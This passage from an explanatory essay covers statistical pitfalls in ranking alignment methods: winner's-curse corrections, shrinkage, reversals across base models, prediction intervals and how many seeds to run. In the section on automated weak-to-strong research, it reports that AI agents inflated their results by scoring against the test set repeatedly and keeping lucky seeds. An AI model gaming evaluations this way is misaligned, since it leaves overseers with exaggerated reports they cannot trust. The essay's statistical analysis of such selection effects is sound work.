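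Solving the same equation with 0.025 and 0.975 in place of ½ gives the ends of a 95% interval. For B, this interval runs from 62.7 to 79.0, while the ordinary interval runs from 71.4 to 79.2. The lower end falls so far because a narrow win is weak evidence. A much worse method could also have scored just above 74.1 with extreme luck.

This conditional interval is correct 95% of the time even if we look only at tables that B wins. Most readers need only a weaker guarantee, that the interval is correct in 95% of all tables, whichever method wins. For these readers, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey recommend a hybrid interval, which is built by calculating a very wide interval that allows for every possible winner and then applying the conditional method within it. For B, the hybrid interval runs from about 69 to 79.

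They applied both corrections to JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high school dropouts. One of its 13 sites, in San Jose, raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the effects at the others were small. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites, where earnings fell by $1,135 on average, a drop that could be due to chance.

In simulations with realistic differences between sites, the winning estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 82% of the time. But San Jose's lead over the other sites was so large that correcting for this winner's curse changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey conclude that the programme really did work better in San Jose than at the new sites, rather than only appearing to because of the winner's curse. They had to reconstruct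 the original standard errors, but the conclusion would change only if these were at least 1.7 times as large.

An alignment method that fails to repeat its success may still have been good in its original setting, particularly if it won by a wide margin. The corrections can show whether luck plausibly explains the original success, but only if the standard error is reliable.

Newer methods relax some of the assumptions. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, introduce a correction that works however the entries' errors are correlated. Errors are correlated when models answer the same questions. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, add a controlled amount of randomness to the choice of winner and list model leaderboards as one use of their method.

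### Shrinkage

Conditional inference corrects one selected entry. Shrinkage adjusts the whole table by moving every score towards the group average:

shrunken score = group average + reliability × (observed average − group average)

reliability = between-method variance/(between-method variance + seed variance/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs per method. A reliability of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and a reliability of 0 gives every method the group average. Reliability is also the correlation we should expect between the scores in two independent repetitions of the same table.

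The calculation for Li's DPO variants goes as follows, leaving out SimPO and AlphaPO, which scored far below the rest.

1. The averages of the other 18 variants have a mean of 50.1% and a variance of 5.84.
2. The variance between seeds, averaged over the 18 variants, is 5.68. With five seeds, chance therefore contributes 5.68/5, or 1.14, to the variance of the averages.
3. The between-method variance is the remainder, 5.84 − 1.14 = 4.70.
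4. The reliability is 4.70/(4.70 + 1.14) = 0.81 with five seeds, and 4.70/(4.70 + 5.68) = 0.45 with one.

So more than half the variance in a single-seed table would be noise. Such a table would rank two randomly chosen variants correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 85% for a five-seed table.

Shrinkage also leads to a more cautious kind of rank, called the expected rank. A method's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of every other method's probability of being truly better. The table shows both results for four of the 18 variants, first with Li's five seeds and then as if each score had come from a single seed.

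| Method | Observed average | Observed rank | Shrunken score, five seeds | Shrunken score, one seed | Expected rank, five seeds | Expected rank, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 1 | 53.2 | 51.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 12 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| BetaDPO | 45.8 | 18 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 17.2 | 14.6 |

With five seeds, shrinkage reduces ORPO's lead over plain DPO from 4.1 points to 3.3. With one seed, it would reduce the lead to 1.9 points, and the expected ranks would move much closer to the middle.

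Shrinking the scores doesn't change their order here because every method has the same number of runs. The order can change when some methods have more runs than others. For example, a score of 54 from a single run would shrink to 51.9, while an average of 53 over five runs would shrink to 52.4 and rank higher.

The reliability is itself an estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, the data are compatible with values from about 0.6 to 0.9 for five seeds and from about 0.25 to 0.7 for one seed. The faulty seeds in Li's software add to the uncertainty. Using the smaller standard deviation of 1.46 points from the runs with working seeds would raise the estimates to 0.93 for five seeds and 0.72 for one.

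### When shrinkage misleads

Shrinkage assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect one entry to be better than another. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter make this their default assumption for schools and hospitals after adjusting for intake. It is less convincing for ORPO, because ORPO includes supervised fine-tuning, which did best among the five methods that Li retrained with working seeds. This is a reason to expect ORPO to do well, so shrinking its score toward the average of the DPO variants may lower it too much.

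Shrinkage can also make a real outlier look less unusual. Using the average and reliability of the 18 variants other than SimPO and AlphaPO, SimPO's clearly poor score of 38.2% would rise to 40.5%, or to 44.7% if it had come from a single run. A method that really was far better than the rest would also lose part of its lead. Including SimPO and AlphaPO raises the reliability to 0.91 with five seeds and 0.68 with one, so two unusual methods can change how far all the other scores move.

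Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey found that the usual form of shrinkage, which assumes that the true values follow a bell curve, can fail badly when they don't. They simulated the choice of the best neighbourhoods for children in 50 American areas. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value over 80% of the time in some areas but 1% in others.

### Choosing a method and estimating its score

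A biased score can still lead to a good choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that people often confuse:

- The winner's score minus its own true score is the error in predicting how the chosen method will perform.
- The winner's score minus the true score of the best method is the error in estimating what the best method can achieve.
- The true score of the best method minus the true score of the chosen one is the regret, or what the user loses by choosing the wrong method.

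With one run of each invented method, the first quantity averages 1.8 points and the second averages 1.0. The third is the first minus the second, and averages 0.8 points.

Someone who has to choose one method and will use it whatever its exact score should care only about regret. If every method has had the same number of runs, taking the top entry is usually the best choice. In the invented example, the top entry's true score averages 73.2, compared with 71.7 for a method picked at random. Correcting the winner's score afterwards wouldn't improve the choice.

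Setting runs aside for an unbiased estimate can make the choice worse. For two methods whose true scores differ by Δ, with a seed standard deviation of σ and *n* runs each,

expected regret = Δ × P(the worse method wins) = Δ × Φ(−Δ/(σ√(2/*n*)))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. For A and B, which are one point apart, the expected regret is 0.24 points if all four runs of each go into the choice and 0.31 if only two do.

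The size of the winner's lead matters when switching methods takes work. A developer who already uses plain DPO might need a gain of at least 2 points to justify rebuilding a training pipeline. ORPO's observed lead of 4.1 points would exceed that threshold whether it came from one seed or five. The shrunken lead would be 3.3 points with five seeds, still above the threshold, but 1.9 points with one seed, just below it.

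No correction is best for every purpose. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of two options, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were equally good or nearly so, while the uncorrected score worked best when one was clearly better. Corrections also tend to make an estimate less precise, which can hide a real improvement over the current method. A developer with a small set of finalists can avoid much of this trade-off by using all the existing runs to choose a winner, then doing a few new runs of the winner and the current method.

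## Whether the order holds on another model

New runs of the winner and the current method can show which is better on the base model they share, but the order may be different on the next base model. More seeds on the first model can't reveal this, because whatever is peculiar to that model affects every run in the same way.

### A lead that depends on the model

The method-by-model interaction in the invented example put A's true score 1 point above B's on the first base model and 3 points below it on the second. For any pair of methods,

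true lead on model *j* = average lead over all models + deviation(*j*)

Let ω be the standard deviation of the true lead across models and σ the seed standard deviation. If a researcher runs both methods *n* times on each of *m* models, then

standard error of the average lead = √(ω²/*m* + 2σ²/(*m* × *n*))

Extra runs per model shrink only the second term. With one model and both standard deviations at 2 points, the standard error is 3.5 points for one run of each method and 2.1 for twenty. More runs can't bring it below 2, and the researcher can't know this because ω can't be estimated from runs on one model.

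Extra seeds can even make a general claim riskier. Suppose two methods are equally good on average over all base models, with the same standard deviations as before. A researcher picks one model at random and tests the difference at the 5% level, accounting only for variation between seeds.

| Runs of each method | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 20 | 55% |
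| 100 | 78% |

With 100 runs, nearly all these differences are real on the tested model, but it is a mistake to present the winner as the better method in general. Even a comparison with many runs can miss a reversal between model sizes. Li notes that a 2025 comparison by Spangher and others covered 17 methods in 3,500 runs but used models of only one size, so it couldn't have detected such a reversal.

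### The tested model as the only one or as a sample

A developer choosing a method for one particular model can ignore all other models. The model is then a fixed effect, and an interval based on seeds is the right one. Someone recommending a method to other people needs to treat the tested model as a random effect, one draw from the many models those people might use.

Psychologists had the same problem with words. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers drawing conclusions about language in general were allowing for their choice of participants but not for their choice of words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies his argument to claims about GPT-4, using the example of two experimenters who each pick a different random set of nouns and verbs. One finds a significantly higher result for the nouns, and the other finds a significantly higher result for the verbs. Both results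 can be correct for the words tested, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.

Clark describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated" in *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a web page summarizing his research. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* support him. In extreme cases, tests that ignored one of the two sources of variation produced at least ten times as many false positives as intended. At the 5% level, that is a false positive rate of 50% or more, similar to the result for 20 runs in the table above.

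In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) use an invented test of cat food to explain the problem. A manufacturer serves two recipes for 28 days, one in the morning and one in the evening, and the cats eat more of the second. Treating the 56 meals as independent gives a p-value of 0.09. But only seven cats took part, and each may have its own taste. Extra meals would measure those seven tastes more precisely without adding any information about other cats. Similarly, extra runs on the same base models would add no information about other base models.

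An analysis can give each base model its own average score and still go wrong by assuming that A's lead over B is the same on all of them. Barr and colleagues warn about the equivalent mistake in experiments with participants, which is to let some participants score higher than others overall but assume that the treatment affects everyone equally. With four base models, five runs of each method per model and the standard deviations used above, an analysis that assumes a constant lead would declare a false winner more than 20% of the time. A simple remedy is to calculate A's lead on each base model and apply an ordinary t-test to those leads.

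Test questions are often a sample too. For a long time, psychologists who sampled both participants and words ran a separate analysis across each and accepted a result if it was significant in both. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that this still produces too many false positives, because neither analysis includes both kinds of variation. A paper that reports one interval for its questions and a separate one for its base models has the same weakness.

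Researchers choose base models that are popular, open and small enough to train, so the models they test are not a random sample. Next year's models will also differ from this year's in ways that no sample can represent. These are valid objections to treating the models as a sample, but they don't justify treating the tested model as fixed, which amounts to assuming that ω is zero. An interval that treats the models as a sample is at least based on the variation that the researcher has seen. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists seldom do even this for the tasks and research sites they clearly want to generalize over.

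In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define the effect of a change in training only for a particular training recipe, which includes the model's architecture, data and all other controllable settings. More runs improve what they call statistical validity, the reliability of the estimate for that recipe. External validity, whether the effect carries over to another recipe, is a separate requirement.

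### SimPO at four sizes of Qwen 2.5

Li's comparison of training methods includes a striking reversal between model sizes. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
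| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Li calls this a complete reversal, which is nearly right. Between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, nine of the ten pairs of methods swapped places. The exception was IPO and KTO, where IPO stayed ahead.

Li also changed the training method between sizes, updating all the weights of the smaller models but using LoRA at 7 billion parameters because full training didn't fit on the hardware. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3 billion parameters, where SFT scored 18.0%, DPO 16.0% and SimPO 6.9%, all close to the results of full training. Li concludes that size causes the reversal, but this assumes that LoRA has the same effect at both sizes. If its effect changes with size, that would be another interaction. The check also needs repeating, because the LoRA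 scores for SFT and SimPO match Li's original scores from full training to the last digit, which is unlikely for separately trained models.

Only the scores at 1.5 billion parameters come from three working seeds per method. At 7 billion, the seeds seem to have had no effect, so each score amounts to a single run. If the seed standard deviation there is the same as in the corrected runs at 1.5 billion (1.46 points), SimPO's lead of 2.0 points over DPO is about one standard error, and DPO could easily be the better method. But SimPO went from 10.4 points behind DPO at 1.5 billion to 2.0 points ahead at 7 billion, a swing of more than five standard errors, which differences between seeds can hardly explain in full.

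The scoring rule explains much of the swing. The main scores use a strict rule that counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. Li also scored some of the original models with a flexible rule that looks for the answer in other formats. The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO under each rule, for the same trained models. The strict figures for the two smaller sizes differ from those in the previous table because the original models were trained before Li corrected the seeds.

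| Size | Strict rule | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −7.7 | −6.8 |
| 3B | −9.6 | −2.4 |
| 7B | +2.0 | −4.0 |

Under the flexible rule, DPO beats SimPO at all three sizes, and SimPO falls from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters. SFT still goes from first at the smaller sizes to last at the largest, so part of the reversal doesn't depend on the rule. Li also attributes SimPO's rise largely to formatting. A program that reads answers in a fixed format needs the strict rule, but a researcher interested in mathematical skill should probably give more weight to the flexible one.

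Formatting also explains why the 3-billion-parameter model seems worse than the smaller one. Before further training, the larger model solved 62.9% of the problems under the flexible rule but 10.7% under the strict rule.

Li reports another reversal, this one between tests instead of models. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, SimPO came second of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. But all five scores lay within 0.54 points of each other, less than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 points). Scores that close can change order by chance, so this result isn't evidence that the ranking depends on the test. It does show that the large differences on GSM8K didn't carry over to MATH.

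### A prediction interval for the next model

SimPO's leads over DPO at the four sizes, under the strict rule, were −7.9, −10.4, −7.5 and +2.0 points. Their average is −6.0, and their standard deviation *s* is 5.4. With *m* models,

confidence interval for the average lead = average ± *t* × *s*/√*m*

prediction interval for one new model = average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*m*)

For four models, the 95% value of *t* is 3.18. The confidence interval runs from −14.6 to 2.7 points. The prediction interval runs from about −25 to 13, so SimPO could be far worse or far better than DPO on a fifth model.

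The prediction interval is wider because it allows for two errors. The 1/*m* under the root accounts for the error in the estimated average, which shrinks as the researcher adds models. The 1 accounts for the new model's deviation from the average, which doesn't shrink. The next table shows what would happen with more models if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

| Models tested | Confidence interval for the average lead | Prediction interval for a new model |
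|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.6 to 2.7 | −25.3 to 13.4 |
| 20 | −8.5 to −3.4 | −17.6 to 5.7 |
| 100 | −7.1 to −4.9 | −16.8 to 4.9 |

With 100 models, DPO would clearly be better on average, but SimPO would still do better on about one new model in seven. A developer would have good reason to start with DPO and some reason to test SimPO too.

Both formulas assume that the leads follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, the four leads support only a weaker prediction. If the next model comes from the same population, its lead is equally likely to take any of the five places when ranked with the other four, so it has a 60% chance of falling between the lowest and highest leads so far, −10.4 and +2.0.

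Either way, the interval applies only if the new model resembles the old ones, and four sizes of one family are not a random sample of base models. They share a developer and much of their design and training, so whatever makes Qwen 2.5 respond unusually to SimPO may affect all four. The interval could be much too narrow for a Llama or Gemma model.

The leads may also depend on model size. They are between −7.5 and −10.4 at the three smaller sizes and positive at the largest. If size is the cause, an interval centred on −6 is wrong for a model with 14 billion parameters and unnecessarily wide for one with 1 billion. With only one larger model, a researcher fitting a trend couldn't tell whether the lead changes gradually with size, changes suddenly at some size, or changes because of LoRA.

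Small models can sometimes be used to predict how large ones will perform. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But they find that such successes are most common for the error in predicting text, which changes smoothly with size, and that predictions often fail when other parts of the training recipe change. Experiments on small models alone can't show which case applies, so Li's advice to test methods at the model size where they will be used is sound. But the advice to prefer SimPO with LoRA from 7 billion parameters upwards rests on one size of one model family.

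We can also roughly estimate ρ, the correlation between methods' results on two base models, from Li's scores. Under the strict rule, ρ is 0.95 between the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models and −0.85 between the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. Under the flexible rule, the latter is about zero. Five methods are far too few for a precise estimate, and SimPO largely determines the strict figures. Still, a researcher who had tested only the two smallest models would have been badly overconfident about results on the 7-billion-parameter model.

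### Comparisons in which the order held

Interactions are sometimes too small to change the order. In the comparison of two kinds of mathematics training data described earlier, the same kind won on all five base models, by 8.2 to 16.2 points. If the average lead is near the middle of that range, and the standard deviation is typical for five values with that range, the 95% prediction interval for the lead on a sixth similar model runs from roughly 2 to 23 points. The same data would probably win on that model too, but the size of the lead would be hard to predict.

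The gains from Mohsin and colleagues' CU-DPO were even more consistent, ranging from 5.6 to 6.4 points on seven base models. A similar calculation gives a prediction interval of about 5 to 7 points. This interval may be too narrow, because the gains are surprisingly close together.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested whether a ranking of preference-training methods would hold after a change in the training process. Its earlier experiments trained models directly on preferences. The new ones first trained each model on example conversations, as the original SimPO work had done, and used five seeds per method. On one 8-billion-parameter model, three methods that don't use a frozen copy of the starting model, including SimPO, scored 50.4% to 51.2%. Methods that use one scored 47% to 48%, so the order of the two groups held. On another model of the same size, all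 the methods scored between 49.0% and 49.6%.

The paper interprets the near tie as a sign that the second model had little left to learn from the preference data. Two details weaken both results. The score is accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, and no method did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. DPO and KTO also have a standard deviation of 0.0 over five seeds on both models, which could come from rounding or from seeds that had no effect.

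Comparisons of safeguards often use few base models. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which compares defences against harmful fine-tuning, uses three, two of them from the Qwen family. With three models, a 95% prediction interval extends about five standard deviations either side of the average lead. If the lead's standard deviation across models were only 1 point, a defence would still have to win by about 5 points on average before the interval excluded a loss on a fourth model.

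Which model families a study tests can matter more than how many models it tests. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models and found signs that ordinary post-training affects tamper resistance in opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3.

A method can keep working on a new model without remaining the best one. Chen and colleagues tried their agents' leading methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, mainly to check whether the methods still helped. To check whether the order held, they would have had to test the losing methods on the larger models too.

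### Rank prediction intervals

A prediction interval can also be built for a rank. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) develops one for AI models evaluated on the same tasks. It gives a range of likely ranks for a model on a task that isn't yet on the leaderboard.

1. For each task, compare the models in pairs and calculate a confidence interval for every model's rank.
2. For each model, sort the lower ends of its intervals across the tasks, and sort the upper ends separately.
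3. Cut off a chosen share of the most extreme values at each end. The most extreme values that remain form the prediction interval.

The guarantee requires only that the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, and that population need not follow a bell curve. The new task's lower end is then equally likely to have any rank among all the lower ends, and the same holds for the upper ends. With *N* old tasks, the chance that the new task extends below the lowest lower end or above the highest upper end can be as high as 2/(*N* + 1).

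For four tasks this is 40%, so the interval can guarantee at most 60% coverage, or 55% after allowing a 5% error rate for the intervals on the separate tasks. Guaranteeing 90% coverage, with 5% allowed for each kind of error, requires 39 tasks. To apply the procedure to alignment methods, a researcher would replace the models with methods and the tasks with base models. Hardly any comparison of alignment methods covers 39 base models.

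The intervals can be wide even with many tasks. Neuhof and Benjamini used 47 MMLU subjects to calculate intervals for 15 language models, aiming for only 45% coverage, and checked them on another 10 subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked consistently, while the other models' ranks varied from subject to subject.

A prediction interval can be wide for different reasons. On TabArena, which compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets, two of the top methods, CAT and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals. CAT's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and very uncertain on others. More data per task would help reduce the uncertainty within each dataset, but it can't make a method rank the same everywhere. If an alignment method has a wide interval, a researcher would need to check its results on each base model to decide whether more seeds could help.

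### From small models to Claude Sonnet 4

Researchers who search for methods on small models usually hope to use them on larger ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports such a search by nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model on a weak model's often mistaken labels. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

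The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (new score − weak model's score)/(score with correct labels − weak model's score)

The weak and strong models were both from the Qwen family, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

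Some of the agents' progress came from deliberately selecting lucky results. They could submit results for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set in effect became part of the search. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. The effect of a lucky seed could then carry over into later generations.

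Selection of this kind may have inflated the 0.97, but it can't explain how well the best method did on new data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, with its settings retuned, the method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code. This could plausibly produce an interaction between method and model, since a method that depends on a particular skill will help only models that have it.

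The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system and a different preference dataset. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, while the best method had recovered 0.97. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether the agents' best method would work on Sonnet 4.

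Wen and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak result. The method asks the model which of two answers is better and uses the strength of its preference to correct mistaken labels, but on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they allowed it only a one-word choice, without reasoning first. They also observe that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents used to find them.

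A better way of asking might fix the method if the one-word choice was the problem, but probably not if the method depended on peculiarities of the small models. The trial can't separate these explanations because it changed the model, the data and the training system together. The method's original score may also have been partly luck, and a gain within the noise doesn't rule out a modest real benefit. Testing the method on a larger model with the original data, and then on the original models with the new data, would narrow down the cause.

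Searching on one pair of models also creates a bias that new seeds can't remove. The winning method probably suits those models unusually well, just as a winning score probably includes some luck. If ρ between two base models is 0.5 and methods' true scores vary equally on both, a method whose true score is 10 points above average on the first has an expected true score only 5 points above average on the second.

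The search can miss good methods for the same reason. Wen and colleagues report that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models because of those models' limited abilities. They think the approaches might work on more capable models. An agent that judges every idea by its score on a 4-billion-parameter model would discard these approaches before anyone tried them on a larger one.

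## How many runs to make and how to publish the result

Researchers who compare alignment methods have to divide limited compute among methods, seeds and base models. The number of seeds they need depends mostly on how small a difference they want to detect. To detect a difference of a point or two, they usually need far more than the three or five seeds that careful papers use.

### Runs needed to detect a difference

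Suppose two methods have *n* runs each and a seed standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/*n*), and a test at the 5% level counts the difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. For a power of 80%, the true difference Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

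*n* = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

The table shows the runs needed for each method, rounded up.

| True difference | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 2.6 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 points | 4 | 12 | 44 |
| 2 points | 9 | 27 | 99 |
| 1 point | 36 | 107 | 393 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula assumes σ is known. A *t*-test estimates σ from the same runs, so it needs about one more run per method.

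Bjarnason and colleagues got the same numbers as the first column for repeated attempts by coding agents. The middle column uses the standard deviation of Li's 20 DPO variants. The last column matches *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, which reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between its own training runs. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in this field are based on too few seeds to support them.

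Other reinforcement-learning researchers raised the problem years earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes training a simulated robot ten times with identical settings, splitting the runs into two groups of five, and finding a "significant" difference between them (*p* = 0.0016). Either the split was very unlucky or the test, which averaged over the whole learning curve, overstated the evidence. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate the number of seeds needed in advance.

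Li expected five seeds to detect a 1-point difference with 80% power, but the power is only about 8% when the standard deviation (σ) is 2.6 points. Li equates 1 point with 0.8 standard deviations, but detecting even a 0.8-standard-deviation difference takes 26 seeds per method. Five seeds can reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations, or 5.3 points here. They could reliably detect a 1-point difference only if σ were no more than half a point, and σ was larger than that for all 20 variants.

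Li's correction for 19 comparisons raises the detectable difference to roughly 3.4 standard deviations, or 9 points. With this correction, detecting a 3-point difference would take 23 seeds per method instead of 12.

With very few runs, σ is also poorly estimated, which adds to the uncertainty. A 95% interval for one method's average extends 9.0 estimated standard deviations to either side with two runs, 2.5 with three, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. In real training runs for *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the average relative width of the intervals fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. The order of the methods was still unclear with three seeds, and the main results use ten.

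A rank test uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to follow a bell curve. But *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that with three runs per method, the test's *p*-value can't fall below 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs each, the lowest possible value is 0.03.

### Showing that two methods are equally good

A comparison that finds no significant difference may simply have had too few runs. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the number of runs this takes. If the methods are exactly equal and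 the power is 80%,

*n* = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.28)²/δ² ≈ 17.1 × σ²/δ²

When σ is 2.6 points, it takes 13 runs of each of two DPO variants to show that they are within 3 points of each other, and 116 runs of each to show that they are within 1 point. Li's advice to stay with plain DPO would need this kind of evidence, and five runs are too few for either margin.

Knopov and Shvai applied the formula to an earlier study of two ways to train an image model, with two runs of each. The methods' scores differed by 0.006, within the chosen margin of 0.01, but the test couldn't confirm that they were equivalent. Even if the methods were identical, the test would have confirmed it only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% power would have taken 12 runs of each method if they were identical, and about 42 runs of each if the true difference was the observed 0.006.

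### Which standard deviation to use

The σ in these formulas is the spread of final scores across independent runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints within one run, or the error from the choice of test questions, in its place, because neither shows how much a new run's score would differ.

Researchers also shouldn't add the error from the test questions to the seed standard deviation if every run uses the same test. In a collection of 25 language models that Knopov and Shvai analysed, doing so on a sentiment test would have raised the requirement from 5 runs per method to 20. Five runs per method are enough for a conclusion about that test.

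An estimate of σ from a few runs can be badly wrong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three training runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a 3-point difference would take 34 runs per method if σ were 4.4, but only 10 if it were 2.3 and more than 1,300 if it were 27.7.

A pilot experiment helps only if the researcher allows for error in its result. Knopov and Shvai tested this with 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs for each of two identical "methods", calculated how many runs an equivalence test would need, and drew that many new runs. Two thirds of the pilots led to too few runs, and the final test succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

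Using a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised the success rate to 78–80%. For a pilot with five runs of each method, the pooled variance is multiplied by 1.74 before it goes into the formula. At the wider of the two margins tested, this raised the average number of runs from 34 to 50, including the pilot. The pilot runs are left out of the final test because their results helped determine its size.

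Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. Verma reports that training with weights compressed to 4 bits cut the standard deviation to about a third, which lowered the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. But the conclusion then applies to compressed training, and a developer who trains at full precision may get a different result.

### Seeds or base models

A researcher who can afford eight runs of each method could make them all on one base model or use eight base models once each. As before, let ω be the standard deviation of A's true lead over B across models. With *s* runs of each method on each of *m* models,

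variance of the average lead = ω²/*m* + 2σ²/(*m* × *s*)

The second term depends only on the total number of runs per method, *m* × *s*, so it is the same however the eight runs are divided. The first term shrinks as the number of models grows. The table uses σ = 2.6 and ω = 2 points.

| Design | Standard error for the average over all models | Standard error for one tested model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 8 seeds | 2.4 | 1.3 |
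| 2 models, 4 seeds each | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 4 models, 2 seeds each | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 8 models, 1 seed each | 1.5 | 3.7 |

Eight seeds on one model suit a developer who will use the method on that model. For a general recommendation, eight models with one seed each give the most precise average, though even this design can reliably detect only an average lead of about 5 points or more. Four models with two seeds each are usually a better choice because they are almost as precise and let the researcher estimate how much of the variation between models is due to chance.

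Someone also has to prepare each added base model and choose settings for each method. If this takes as much work as *C* pairs of runs (one run of each method), the best number of seeds per model is about √(*C* × 2σ²/ω²). With the values above, that is two seeds if *C* is 1 and four if *C* is 4.

A pilot can supply the variances for such a plan. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for agents in simulated mazes, estimates how much variation comes from seeds, maps and repeated evaluations, then calculates how precise an average would be with different numbers of each.

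### The same seeds for every method

Researchers can train every method with the same list of seeds, so that run 1 of A and run 1 of B see the examples in the same order. If some orders are good for both methods, part of the luck cancels, as it does with shared test questions. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the gain. If both methods have the same standard deviation,

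variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*

where ρ is now the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, and a negative correlation increases it.

Sharma tested this in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income and found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, pairing narrowed the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality from [−0.097, 0.018] to [−0.052, −0.027], which excludes zero.

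Language-model training may benefit much less, because two runs with different loss functions soon move apart even if they see the same data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), holding one source of randomness fixed reduced the standard deviation of the final loss only slightly, from 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied to 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

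Li's corrected runs used the same three seeds for every method. DPO's scores correlated at 0.85 with KTO's and at −0.98 with SimPO's. Pairing runs by seed would reduce the standard error of the difference between DPO and KTO from 1.3 points to 0.9, but raise the error for DPO and SimPO from 1.3 to 1.7. Three seeds are far too few to tell whether either correlation is real.

Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom for estimating the error. With five seeds, the paired interval is likely to be narrower only if ρ exceeds about 0.3, and with three seeds only if it exceeds about 0.6. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) rightly recommends sharing seeds, since it requires no extra compute. But researchers should choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before they see the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards overstates the precision.

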